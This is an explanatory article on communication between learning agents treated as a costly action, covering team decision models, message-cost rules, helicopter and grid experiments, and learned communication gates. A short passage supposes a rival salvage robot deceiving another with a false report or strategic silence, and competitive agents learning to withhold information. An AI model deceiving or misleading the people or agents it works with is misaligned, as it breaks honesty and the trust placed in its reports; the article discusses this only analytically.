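# Communication between learning agents as a costly action: deception, strategic disclosure and coordination failures

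## What does it mean to treat a message as an action with a cost?

Research on groups of learning machines often treats a message as an action with a cost, which one machine takes to influence what another does next. Suppose two robots are searching a damaged building for a leaking gas valve, and one of them, the scout, finds it while its partner is still checking rooms two floors up. The scout can radio the position, or it can stay silent and start on the valve alone. A call uses battery, takes up a channel that other crews share, and interrupts the partner. Silence has no immediate cost, but the partner may go on checking empty rooms for another ten minutes. Or the partner may come downstairs and see the valve for itself, in which case the call would have been unnecessary.

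Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, analyzed a similar case in which two helicopters cross enemy territory. The escort can destroy a radar station somewhere on the route. The transport cannot, so it flies low and at half speed until it knows that the radar is gone. Once the escort has destroyed the radar, it can send one message, "clear", or none. The message costs the team between 0 and 1 units of reward, and the transport has some chance of seeing the destruction without it; Pynadath and Tambe vary both figures. The team earns a fixed reward for each time step that a helicopter spends at the destination, so it loses reward if the transport arrives late. The escort must weigh that loss against the cost of the message.

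### Agents, rewards and partial views

In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a robot, a bidding program or a language model with access to tools. Its policy is the rule that maps what it has observed so far to what it does next. A reward is a number the agent receives after acting, which designers use to indicate how well things are going. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns its policy by trying actions and shifting towards those that led to higher rewards, rather than following a policy written by hand.

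Q-learning is the best-known method of this sort. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s, and corrects the estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the situation that followed. The term with "max" is the estimate for the best action a′ available there, γ discounts later rewards, and α sets the size of the correction. If the step went better than the old estimate, the bracket is positive and the estimate rises. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) builds much of the multi-agent theory on this rule. The rule works the same way whether a is a step forward or a radio call, but the sender gains something from a call only if the receiver understands it and acts on it. The sender's learning therefore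 depends on what the receiver has already learned.

Agents built on large language models mostly skip this stage. They are already trained on text, and a prompt gives them the task and the options. Amato describes one such system, CoELA, in which a program lists the available plans, including sending a message, and prompts a language model to pick one. The model picks without using a reward, but it has the same choice as the scout, between sending a message and doing something else.

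Messages matter only because agents have partial views. The scout does not know where its partner is, and the partner does not know about the valve. If both could see the whole building, neither would have anything to report. The standard model of this situation is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It specifies the agents, the possible states of the world, the actions open to each agent, and the probability of each next state given the current state and everyone's actions. It also specifies the probability of each observation an agent might make, and a single reward that the whole team receives.

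*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) illustrates the model with two robots that must meet on a grid as soon as possible. Each robot observes only its own coordinates. A move may fail and leave the robot where it was, and every move carries a small penalty, so the quickest meeting earns the highest reward. A solution gives each robot a policy that depends only on that robot's own history of observations.

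In the early 2000s, both pairs of researchers added a second kind of action to this model. Domain actions, such as flying or moving, change the world, while communication actions change only what other agents believe. In Pynadath and Tambe's version, each time step has two halves. Every agent first observes and chooses a message, then reads what the others have sent and chooses a domain action. Pynadath and Tambe assume that messages arrive instantly and intact, so that everyone knows a message has arrived and knows that everyone else knows it, a condition called common knowledge. Goldman and Zilberstein give each message a cost and include a null message with zero cost, so silence is also a communication action that an agent can choose.

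The two sorts of action are harder to separate outside the model. A robot that turns sharply towards a doorway may tell a watching partner as much as a radio call would. A robot can also learn about its partner without any signal. In one variant of the grid, certain squares can hold only one robot, so a robot on such a square knows that its partner is somewhere else. Pynadath and Tambe concede that the distinction can blur, but keep it because it lets them isolate the effect of messages and assign them a separate cost.

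### What a message costs

In one model, the team's reward is the sum of a reward for domain actions and a reward for messages, and the reward for messages is never positive. A message can therefore benefit the team only by changing what its receivers do later.

The most obvious cost of a message is using the channel. Robots use bandwidth and energy, and language models use tokens, which are the words and word fragments they read and write. Providers usually bill by the token. Goldman and Zilberstein also count the work of computing what to send.

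Delay and attention are easier to overlook because they fall largely on the receiver. A robot waiting for a report is not searching. Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026) point out in *What Should Agents Say?* that when several language-model agents share one running transcript, every later agent rereads whatever an earlier one wrote. If the first of four agents in a line writes a 1,000-token plan, the other three together read at least 3,000 more tokens. Huang and colleagues tested a format that strips each message down to the action taken, the evidence behind it and the result. In one test, two agents each held half of the paragraphs needed to answer a question. With the largest model in the study, the stripped format used 4,821 tokens per question, against 8,857 for a system that kept every free-form message in the history. It also scored higher, with 61.5 against 50.1 on a 100-point measure of overlap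 with the correct answer. Brevity alone did not explain this, since other short formats sometimes dropped information the next agent needed.

Reading a message can make the receiver perform worse, even when sending it takes little effort. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a message as the receiver's gain minus a "protocol tax", which covers the effort of parsing the message and the distraction of irrelevant content. In the paper's experiments, a larger language model with the full context briefed a smaller one that had to take the next step. On a benchmark of coding tasks, where the smaller model lacked useful context, the briefings raised the share of correct steps from 0.633 to 0.775. On a benchmark of tool use, where the smaller model already did well alone, they lowered it from 0.889 to 0.653. The paper's controller for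 managing such exchanges therefore includes "skip" as an option.

A message can also be costly because it reveals information that others can use. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) distinguishes acting alone from acting among others. When an action reveals something to the agent itself, that is a benefit, but revealing the same thing to others is a cost whenever they can use it to their advantage. For example, a buyer who mentions the most she would pay uses almost no bandwidth but may lose a good deal of money.

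Who bears these costs depends on how the agents' rewards relate. When all agents share one reward, every cost reduces that reward, whoever sent the message. Goldman and Zilberstein allow the cost to be charged either to each sender or once per exchange when two agents swap information, but the team bears it in both cases. Exposure among such teammates has no cost, because none of them would gain by using the information against the sender. It becomes a cost to the team when competitors can listen in.

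When agents have different rewards, they no longer share the costs of a message. The sender uses its own battery or tokens and is the only one exposed, while the receiver spends time reading. A self-interested sender therefore has reason to consider what it reveals, but little reason to consider how much of others' time it wastes.

Much early work with deep neural networks left these costs out. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016), agents had a narrow channel with a limited set of symbols, so they had to learn what to send. But a message had "no direct impact on the environment or reward", and sending one carried no penalty. A 2025 survey, *Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, finds that most methods still assume communication that is instantaneous, reliable and unlimited in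 bandwidth. An agent trained under those assumptions has little reason to learn when not to send a message, and its results may overstate how well it would perform on a battery-powered robot.

### Shared rewards and mixed motives

In a shared-reward team, all agents receive the same reward. Pynadath and Tambe call the members selfless because none has a private goal, so none gains by misleading another. The two robots looking for the gas valve are such a team.

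The robots might instead belong to two rival salvage firms, each of which keeps what its own robot finds. Both firms still lose if the robots collide or search the same rooms twice, so the scout gains by reporting which rooms it has finished searching, though it loses by reporting where the valuables are. In this mixed-motive setting, where the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict, the scout may benefit from sharing the first kind of information and withholding the second in a single call.

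In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the left, because no driver does better by switching sides alone.

Cheap talk is communication that is free, binds nobody and cannot be checked. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied firms that talk before deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one of them. Cheap talk always has a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and receivers ignore them. How much it can improve on babbling depends on how closely the parties' interests align.

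In verifiable disclosure, a sender can withhold facts but cannot fake them. For example, a house seller with a surveyor's report can show it to the buyer or withhold it, but cannot change its findings.

A costly signal is a message that receivers can believe because sending it costs more when it is false. The textbook example is schooling. If a hard degree takes far more effort for less able students, an employer can treat it as evidence of ability, even when the course taught nothing useful for the job.

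### How a message fails

An honest message can omit information the receiver needs. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give the example of two agents checking an order for a connector that comes in two equally likely types. One agent knows which type the customer ordered, and the other knows which type the warehouse delivered. Asked for the probability that order and delivery match, each correctly answers 50 per cent, whatever it has seen. Exchanging these answers teaches them nothing, whereas exchanging the connector types tells them whether the order and delivery match. Chu and Shen ran a fuller version with language models, adding capacity and temperature to the specifications. Combining the agents' probability reports by a Bayesian formula gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while forwarding the specifications themselves gave 60 out of 60. Neither agent stood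 to gain from the omission, which resulted from the format of the messages.

A sender can also fail the receiver by choosing messages that serve itself, even if they are all true. Garrido-Merchán retells a standard example from economics. A judge convicts whenever the probability of guilt is at least one half, and 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. A prosecutor who wants convictions would get none with no investigation and 30 per cent with a perfect one. The prosecutor instead commits in advance to an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Of every hundred defendants, 60 are flagged and 30 of those are guilty, so the probability that a flagged defendant is guilty is exactly one half, and the judge convicts all 60. The judge knows how the investigation works and assigns the correct probability of guilt in every case, but the prosecutor has controlled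 how much the judge learns.

Deception goes further and leaves the receiver believing something false, to the sender's advantage. The salvage scout that has found valuables in the east wing might radio that the wing is empty, so that the rival robot turns away. If scouts normally report every find, it could also deceive the rival by staying silent, because the rival would take silence to mean that there was nothing there. A false belief alone does not show deception, though, since a scout with a broken sensor might send the same "east wing empty" message to its own teammate in good faith. Telling the two cases apart would require a record of what the scout had observed and what it stood to gain.

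## When is a message worth its cost?

In a team with a shared reward, a message is worth sending if it raises the team's expected future reward by more than it costs. This increase may be hard to estimate for an escort helicopter that has just destroyed the radar, because it depends on how far the transport still has to fly, whether the transport saw the explosion, and what the transport will do if it hears nothing.

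### Putting a price on messages

Pynadath and Tambe built their model, the communicative multiagent team decision problem or COM-MTDP, to make this comparison. At each time step the whole team receives

R(s, a, σ) = R_task(s, a) + R_message(s, σ), with R_message ≤ 0

Here s is the state of the world, a is the agents' domain actions and σ is their messages. The message term is zero when communication is free and negative otherwise. The team tries to maximise the expected sum of R over a fixed number of steps.

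Each agent has two belief states in a time step, one before communication and one after. A belief state in this model is the agent's complete record of its observations and the messages it has received. The pre-communication belief state includes the newest observation, and the post-communication belief state also includes the messages that have just arrived. For example, the transport's record may contain nothing about the radar before the escort's message arrives. Afterwards it contains "clear", and the transport can climb and speed up in the same step.

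### Why free messages are simple

If messages are free and each agent can send everything it observes, no communication policy does better than having every agent report every observation. Pynadath and Tambe prove this by showing that a fully informed team can imitate any other team.

Suppose a team earns an expected reward of 10 under a policy without full reporting, perhaps one in which the escort stays silent or even lies about its position. If every agent instead reports everything it observes, each agent knows all the observations as well as the old policy, so it can work out which messages its teammates would have sent and how it would have responded. If every agent responds that way, the team earns 10 again, and the extra information may allow it to earn more.

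The imitating team earns the same task reward, minus the cost of its messages. If the old policy was silent, and two agents now each send a report at every one of 20 steps at a cost of 0.1 per report, the imitating team earns 10 − 4 = 6. Full reporting is then better only if the extra information adds more than 4 to the task reward.

The proof also requires agents that can read everything at no cost and ignore what they do not need. The smaller language models that Xie and colleagues tested performed worse on one benchmark after reading a briefing, so they could not always do this. For such agents, full reporting can do harm even when sending messages costs nothing.

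### How prices make planning harder

Pynadath and Tambe also asked how hard it is to find the best policy. They used four standard classes of problem:

- P: a computer can solve the problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.
- NP: a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take much longer.
- PSPACE: a computer can solve the problem with a polynomial amount of memory, though perhaps not in polynomial time.
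- NEXP: even checking a proposed solution may take exponential time.

A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. No polynomial-time method can solve every case of a NEXP-complete problem.

The difficulty depends on what messages cost and on what the agents can observe:

| | Each agent sees the full state | Agents' combined observations reveal the state | Even combined observations leave doubt | Agents observe nothing |
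|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | P-complete | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete | NP-complete |
| Messages at any price | P-complete | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete | NP-complete |
| Free messages | P-complete | P-complete | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |

Messages make no difference in the outer columns, because the agents either know everything already or have nothing to report. In the middle columns, free messages reduce the difficulty of team planning to about that of planning for one agent, because the agents can pool their observations at every step and a planner can treat them as a single agent.

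Costly messages do not make the problem easier in the worst case. A method that handles every message cost must handle costs so high that agents never send messages, and those cases are as hard as having no communication. Goldman and Zilberstein reach the same conclusion for their model. Replacing the cost with limits on when agents can communicate does not help either, since *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) proves that a model with such limits is equivalent to Goldman and Zilberstein's.

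A particular team may still face an easier problem. Pynadath and Tambe point out that the results for free messages also hold wherever full reporting remains the best policy despite its cost. A designer who lowers the cost of messages enough may therefore also simplify the planning. Simpler planning does not guarantee a better result, however, since removing every sensor would lower the difficulty from NEXP to NP but leave the team to act without observations.

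### A simple rule for sending

Most teams cannot compute an optimal policy, so designers use simpler rules. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) describes one used in STEAM, a program that coordinated simulated helicopter pilots and soccer players. The rule applies when an agent learns something that should end a shared task, for example that the team has achieved its goal.

Let B be the team's benefit from ending the task together and C the cost of a message. If the agent sends the message, the team gets B − C. If the agent stays silent, its teammates may already know. With probability τ they do not, and the team pays a penalty M for miscoordination, so silence is worth B − τM on average. B appears in both expressions and drops out, which leaves a short rule: send if

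τ × M > C

Suppose a message costs 0.5, and the penalty for staying silent when teammates lack the information is 2. If the probability that they lack it is 0.3, the expected penalty for silence is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so the agent should send the message. If the probability is 0.2, the expected penalty is only 0.4, so the agent should stay silent. The two options are equal at a probability of 0.25.

In good visibility, pilots following this rule reported enemy tanks on the route but not their own arrival at a waypoint. Their teammates had probably seen both, but missing the tanks carried a high penalty, whereas missing the arrival would do little harm.

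A pilot may also be unsure whether a distant tank is a threat at all. Tambe's extended rule includes the probability δ that the task really should end, and a nuisance cost N for ending it by mistake:

δ × τ × M > C + (1 − δ) × N

For example, let τ be 0.2, M be 10, C be 0.5 and N be 2. A pilot who is certain of the threat weighs an expected benefit of 2 against a cost of 0.5 and sends the message. If the pilot thinks a threat is only 50 per cent likely, the expected benefit falls to 1 and the expected cost rises to 1.5, so the pilot does not send it. The pilot can instead send a weaker message, which warns of a possible threat without ending the task. Tambe gives this warning no nuisance cost but a smaller benefit.

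The rule takes almost no computation, but it needs estimates of these quantities. Tambe used only the values low, medium and high. STEAM estimated τ by assuming that teammates in the same place could see the same things, and its designers set the penalty and the message cost.

### The helicopter experiment

Pynadath and Tambe tested the STEAM rule on their two helicopters. The route has positions 0 to 9 followed by the destination, and the radar is equally likely to be at any position from 1 to 8. The escort moves one position per step. The transport moves half a position when flying low and a full position when flying normally, but the enemy destroys it if it flies normally before the radar is gone.

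They varied the cost of the "clear" message and the observability of the radar's destruction, each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At distance d from the radar, the transport sees the destruction for itself with probability λe^(−d(1−λ)), where λ is the observability. It never sees the destruction when λ is 0 and always does when λ is 1. When λ is 0.5 and the transport is two positions away, the probability is about 0.18.

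For each combination, Pynadath and Tambe calculated the team's expected reward under different policies for the escort. A silent escort never sent "clear". Under the "always tell" policy, which they took from a 1995 system by Jennings, the escort sent "clear" every time it destroyed the radar. The escort could also follow STEAM, with the penalty for miscoordination set to low or medium.

They measured each policy against a locally optimal one. At the moment the escort first knows that the radar is gone, this policy compares two expected totals:

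Δ = E[reward if it sends "clear" now] − E[reward if it never does]

The escort sends the message if Δ is at least zero. STEAM uses one number for the chance of miscoordination and another for its penalty. The locally optimal policy instead averages over every way the flight might continue, weighted by probability. It is only locally optimal because it leaves out the option of sending the message later.

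Across all combinations, the silent policy lost an average of 0.160 units of reward relative to the locally optimal policy, and the "always tell" policy lost 0.161. STEAM lost 0.063 with the low penalty and 0.083 with the medium one. The silent policy did badly when sending a message reduced reward only slightly and the transport rarely saw the destruction, with a maximum loss of 0.700. The "always tell" policy did badly in the opposite conditions, and its loss reached a maximum of 1.000 when the escort gave up 1 unit of reward to report something the transport already knew.

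STEAM usually followed the better of the two fixed policies, but its maximum loss was still 0.587. For any given cost and observability, it either always sent the message or never did, whereas the locally optimal policy also depended on the transport's position. A transport at position 2 needs 16 more steps if it flies low and 8 if it flies normally, so a message saves 8 steps. At position 4, a message saves only 6. A high-cost message may therefore be worth sending early in the flight but not later. With the medium penalty, STEAM also sent too many messages when observability was low and message cost was high. Earlier work reported one such case as an exception.

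The results also count against a principle of joint intentions theory, an influential account of teamwork. Under this principle, an agent that learns its team has achieved a shared goal must bring about mutual belief, the theory's counterpart to common knowledge. Without a message, the helicopters could be sure of reaching mutual belief only if observability was 1. Yet for many combinations of cost and observability, the locally optimal escort sometimes stayed silent. Mutual belief earned the team nothing in itself, so a message was worth sending only if the transport would then arrive early enough to make up for the message's cost.

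Pynadath and Tambe also searched all possible policies for the best one overall. When observability was high, the best escort waited one step after destroying the radar and watched the transport. If the transport sped up, it had evidently seen the destruction, so the escort did not send a message. If it was still flying slowly, the escort sent "clear". The search found this strategy without having it programmed in. But the best policy beat the locally optimal one by only 0.011 on average and 0.120 at most, and finding it took more than 150 minutes, compared with under 5 seconds for the locally optimal policy.

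The averages depend on the ranges Pynadath and Tambe chose, and a team whose messages are nearly free would see a larger gap between telling and staying silent. The helicopters also knew every probability in the model and had only one message to consider. Pynadath and Tambe expected the ranking of the policies to hold with more decisions but did not test this.

### What to send when every message costs the same

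Agents with many possible messages must also decide what to say. Goldman and Zilberstein proved that an agent sometimes needs to choose only between sending its latest observation and sending nothing. Their proof assumes that the agents' combined observations reveal the full state of the world and that every message costs the same. It also assumes that both agents send their information whenever either starts an exchange, and that messages arrive without delay.

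The two robots trying to meet on a grid satisfy these conditions. Once they exchange coordinates, both know the full state, so a history of earlier positions would add no information about where they are now. They planned together beforehand, so they do not need to exchange promises or instructions. A shorter message would save nothing, because every message has the same cost.

The robots still have to decide when to talk. If neither robot's movements or observations affect the other's, each can base this decision on the last state they shared, its own current position and the time. Finding the best policy is NP-complete, as it is without messages.

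The result no longer holds when some messages cost less than others. A robot might then do better to send one coordinate, or only its distance from a known landmark. Similarly, when language model use is billed by the token, a summary may cost far less than the document an agent has read. Chu and Shen's agents did better forwarding the raw specifications than sharing probabilities, but those specifications were short.

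One way to make planning manageable is to divide the team's problem into separate problems for single agents, which work alone between exchanges of information (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011, *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs*). Two robots might tell each other their positions, each head for an agreed square, and then share their positions again. Goldman and Zilberstein give a search method that finds the best such division, and planning becomes much easier if the designer allows only certain kinds of behaviour between exchanges.

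### When agents can learn to communicate efficiently

Agents that must learn what to send face a problem at least as hard, because they may not know how their actions affect the world. Liu, You and Zhang (2026) asked when such learning is feasible in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*. An information structure describes who knows what, and when. In their model, agents share some information routinely and can share more at a cost.

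In a quasi-classical information structure, whenever one agent's action affects what another agent knows, the second agent also has the information behind that action. If the escort turns left because it has seen a tank, the transport knows what the escort saw by the time it sees the turn. Without that information, the transport must guess why the escort turned, and the escort may choose its turns partly to send signals. Each helicopter's best policy then depends on how the other interprets its actions, which makes planning much harder.

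Liu and colleagues show that without a quasi-classical information structure, finding even a nearly optimal policy is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE. This holds even when the team's combined observations are informative. If messages carry a high penalty, the agents cannot share enough information to make the structure quasi-classical.

A quasi-classical structure is not enough by itself, because paid messages can disrupt it. Liu and colleagues therefore add three main conditions:

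- Agents decide what to share using only information that the whole team already has.
- Agents neither use nor share records of past actions that had no effect on the world.
- For each agent, the combined observations of its teammates are good enough to distinguish different situations.

They prove that dropping any one of these conditions can make the problem intractable again. With all three, and with informative observations, the team's common information determines what the agents should believe, whatever policies they followed earlier. A planner can then work backwards from the last step without considering every possible past policy. If each single-step decision is also easy enough, the agents can find a nearly optimal policy in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. They can also learn one from a quasi-polynomial number of samples.

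Liu and colleagues give eight patterns of routine sharing for which this works, some with further restrictions on the task. In one, every agent learns the others' observations and actions one step late. In another, a single agent controls how the world changes and shares its information immediately, while the others share theirs after a delay.

Liu and colleagues' condition severely restricts what agents can use to decide whether to send a message. In the helicopter experiment, the escort sent "clear" because it had just seen the radar destroyed. Under this condition, it could plan to share its observation at a certain step, but it could not decide to speak because of what it had just seen. The guarantee therefore does not cover a learned gate that sends or withholds messages based on an agent's private observations.

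Similar conditions matter when the state and actions are continuous quantities, such as the positions and speeds of vehicles in formation. *Joint Communication-Control Strategy Optimization with Partially Nested Information Structures* (You and Zhang, 2026) studies systems that respond linearly to control, with penalties that grow with the square of errors and effort. If the agents fix in advance what they will share and when, then under suitable conditions the best control is a linear function of what each agent knows and can be computed directly from standard equations. Without those conditions, the best control may be nonlinear, or there may be no best policy.

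Liu and colleagues also tested their learning method on two small benchmarks, with 20 random seeds for each setting. Agents always learned one another's observations and actions one step late, but they could pay to share information immediately. In the first benchmark, agents must work out which of two doors hides a tiger. Over ten steps, they scored 3.31 with no immediate sharing. With costs deducted, they scored 3.37 when each shared item cost 0.1, 3.51 at a cost of 0.05, and 3.69 at 0.01. When they shared everything for free, they scored 3.87.

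The second benchmark, in which agents try to meet on a three-by-three grid, gave a stranger result. These are the average scores after deducting the cost of messages:

| Steps | No extra sharing | 0.1 per item | 0.05 per item | 0.01 per item | Everything shared for free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
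| 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.15 |

The agents communicated more when messages cost less. Over ten steps, they spent nothing on messages at 0.1 per item, an average of 0.18 at 0.05 per item (enough for about four items), and an average of 0.22 at 0.01 per item (enough for about 22).

From six steps on, however, agents that shared everything for free scored lower than agents that paid 0.01 or 0.05 per item. From eight steps on, they also scored lower than agents with no extra sharing. An optimal team could always ignore free information, so having it cannot lower that team's score. The agents must therefore have learned poor policies. They may have struggled because full sharing gave them many more possible histories to learn from. If so, a small cost may have helped by limiting how much information they had to process, though the experiment did not test this.

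## How do agents learn what to send, to whom and when?

In Pynadath and Tambe's helicopter experiment, the designers fixed the message "clear", its meaning and the right response, and left only the choice of when to send it. Agents trained by reinforcement learning often start with just a channel and a set of symbols, and no agreement on what the symbols mean.

### Learning a code from scratch

A message earns reward only if the receiver responds to it usefully, and the receiver can learn a useful response only if the sender already uses its symbols consistently. Foerster and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small game. The sender sees a random digit s₁, either 0 or 1, and sends one bit. The receiver sees its own random digit s₂, reads the bit and chooses an action a, also 0 or 1. Both agents then receive

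r = (−1)^(s₁ + s₂ + a)

which is 1 if the sum is even and −1 if it is odd. The receiver cannot choose well without knowing s₁. Until it can read the sender's bit, either action brings 1 half the time and −1 half the time. The sender's two messages look equally worthless, because the receiver's action does not yet depend on them. Q-learning has nothing to correct here, because every estimate is zero and so is every average reward. The agents are babbling, and only a lucky run of matching habits can get them out of it.

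In 2016, Foerster and colleagues proposed two methods that later work still uses as reference points. Reinforced inter-agent learning, or RIAL, treats a message as one more action to learn by trial and error. Each agent's network estimates a Q-value for every possible move and another for every possible message. The agent usually picks the move and the message with the highest values, but occasionally chooses at random. Because moves and messages are valued separately, an agent with 4 moves and 8 messages needs 12 estimates instead of the 32 needed to cover every combination. Foerster and colleagues also had to drop the common technique of relearning from stored past episodes, because an agent's teammates had changed since those episodes took place.

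One test of RIAL was a riddle about prisoners in separate cells. Each day a warden takes one prisoner, chosen at random, to a room with a light switch. The prisoner can flip the switch, and can also announce that everyone has now visited the room. All the prisoners go free if the announcement is true and die if it is false. The switch is a one-bit message to whoever comes next. With four prisoners and ten days, each prisoner has 4^88,572 possible policies, so random search is hopeless. RIAL solved the riddle for three prisoners within 5,000 episodes. With four, prisoners who each trained a separate network did no better than prisoners who could not communicate. Training a single network for all of them made learning easier, since they no longer had to arrive at the same code independently.

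Differentiable inter-agent learning, or DIAL, removes much of the guesswork by connecting the agents' networks during training. The sender's message is a number, such as 0.3, that feeds into the receiver's network. After the receiver acts, the training program calculates how the receiver's error would change if that number were slightly higher or lower. It passes this slope, or gradient, back through the channel to adjust the sender's network. Under RIAL, the sender learns only how its chosen message turned out, while under DIAL it also learns which way to change the message. In the small game above, the gradient depends on what the receiver saw and did, so the good and bad outcomes no longer cancel out.

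After training, the agents can send only bits, so DIAL rounds each number to 0 or 1. Foerster and colleagues added noise to the channel during training, which pushed the messages towards two well-separated values, so rounding changed them little. In one test, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to guess the other's after exchanging four bits, one per step. DIAL agents learned a binary code for the ten digits, while RIAL agents failed to learn the task.

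DIAL requires a trainer with access to both agents' networks, and it trains the sender to reduce the receiver's error. This suits a team whose members share a reward. Two rival salvage firms would have no such trainer for their robots, and neither firm would want its robots' messages shaped for the other's benefit.

### Learning when to stay silent

Agents in another early system, CommNet, sent their entire hidden state at every step. A hidden state is the list of numbers in which a network stores what it has seen so far. Each agent received the average of the others' hidden states, so none could keep anything private. *Learning When to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018) added a gate to this design to make IC3Net.

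At each step, a small network reads agent j's hidden state h_j and sets its gate g_j for the next step to 1 (send) or 0 (stay silent). Agent i then receives

c_i = C × (sum of g_j × h_j over all other agents) ÷ (J − 1)

Here J is the number of agents and C is a learned matrix that translates hidden states into a form the receiver can use. If two of four teammates send, agent i receives the sum of their two hidden states divided by four. It adds c_i to its own observation, updates its hidden state and chooses a move. Gradients can't pass through a yes-or-no choice, so Singh and colleagues trained the gate with REINFORCE, which makes a choice more likely when higher rewards follow it. They also gave each agent its own reward, which let them use the same network for teams and for rivals.

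They tested the gate on predators with limited vision searching a grid for a prey that cannot move. Each predator loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the prey. After that, its reward per step depends on how many predators are there:

| Setting | One predator at the prey | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Mixed | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Competitive | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.017 |

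Cooperative predators learned to send messages at almost every step. In the mixed setting, where a predator neither gains nor loses when others arrive, they sent messages only some of the time. Competing predators rarely sent any, and mostly before reaching the prey, when pooling what they had seen could speed up everyone's search. Once a predator had found the prey, it stopped sending messages, because guiding a second predator there would have halved its reward.

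Singh and colleagues also gave the prey a gate and a reward of 0.05 for every step until a predator caught it. The prey learned to stay silent in all three settings. Sending carried no penalty in any of these tests, so the prey stayed silent only because its hidden state would have helped the predators find it. Learning took longest in the cooperative setting, where the prey shared its network with predators that were learning to send constantly.

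The prey could send its hidden state or withhold it, but it could not send a false one. Its silence revealed nothing about its position because it was silent everywhere. When a sender's silence depends on what it knows, a receiver can draw conclusions from that silence. Game theorists have studied such inferences in detail.

IC3Net's higher scores on other tasks do not all come from the gate. In a traffic game where cars must cross junctions without seeing each other, it succeeded 89.3 per cent of the time at medium difficulty, against 54.3 per cent for CommNet. Singh and colleagues attribute this gain to individual rewards, because they had fixed the gate open for that game. In a StarCraft search task, CommNet's agents won 9.2 per cent of the time, compared with 18.0 per cent for agents with the same shared reward but no messages. The CommNet agents tended to gather in one place before searching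 together, which covers a map slowly.

*When to Communicate* (2026) criticises IC3Net's gate as a black box that is trained only on reward and has no explicit measure of uncertainty or of how much the agents' beliefs differ. The escort's optimal rule, by contrast, depended on what the transport probably knew. A learned gate may approximate such a rule, but an engineer cannot identify the rule by inspecting the network.

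### Choosing whom to listen to

In a large group, averaging everyone's messages can obscure the one that matters. *Learning Attentional Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2018) introduced ATOC, in which an "attention unit" determines whether an agent needs to communicate at a given moment. A bidirectional recurrent network then serves as the channel and combines the agents' information.

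TarMAC, introduced in *TarMAC* (2018), leaves the selection to the receiver. Each agent broadcasts a message with two parts, a signature k that indicates what sort of information it holds, and a value v that contains the information. Each receiver computes a query q from its own situation and compares it with every signature. The better the match, the more weight that message gets. In standard soft attention, the weights are

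α_j = exp(q · k_j) ÷ sum of exp(q · k) over all messages

and the receiver adds up the values v in proportion to them. Suppose a robot at a gas valve needs a wrench. A report about tools might match its query with a score of 2, and a report about empty rooms with a score of 0. The weights are then 0.88 and 0.12, so the tool report dominates.

Because these weights always add up to one, a receiver that gets a single irrelevant message gives it full weight. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that TarMAC performed poorly or failed to train in some experiments. A modified version that scores each message separately from 0 to 1 did better. With this scoring, a receiver can give low weight to every message.

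Attention of this kind helps the receiver but saves no bandwidth, because every agent still broadcasts. *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a later system, G2ANet, that combines both kinds of selection. It uses "hard" attention to decide whether communication should happen, then "soft" attention to weigh the messages that remain.

### Why charging for messages is harder than it looks

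Agents that can save bandwidth by sending an empty message may not learn to do so. In *MUTE*, Zuo, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents this option on three tasks and found that they still sent non-empty messages 93 to 98 per cent of the time. They attribute this to the shared, delayed reward. A team may exchange hundreds of messages before it wins or loses, so it is hard to tell whether leaving out any one of them helped.

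Part of the explanation may simply be that sending was free in this test, so the agents had little to gain from silence. When messages are free and agents can ignore what they do not need, no policy beats full reporting. Agents have more reason to stay silent on a radio channel, where a message can interfere with a teammate's. In *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu and Krishnamachari (2026) trained agents on a simulated radio channel where messages could collide, fade or get blocked by obstacles. Their system, CLOVER, learns one Q-value for each combination of a move and a choice to transmit or stay silent. It deducts no reward for sending a message, so any benefit of silence has to come through the team's later rewards.

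In a predator-prey game, CLOVER's agents learned to transmit about 65 per cent of the time and performed about as well as agents that always transmitted. They transmitted most at the start, when none of them knew where the others were, and around the time one of them found the prey. In one recorded game, a predator that could not see the prey turned round as soon as a teammate reported finding it.

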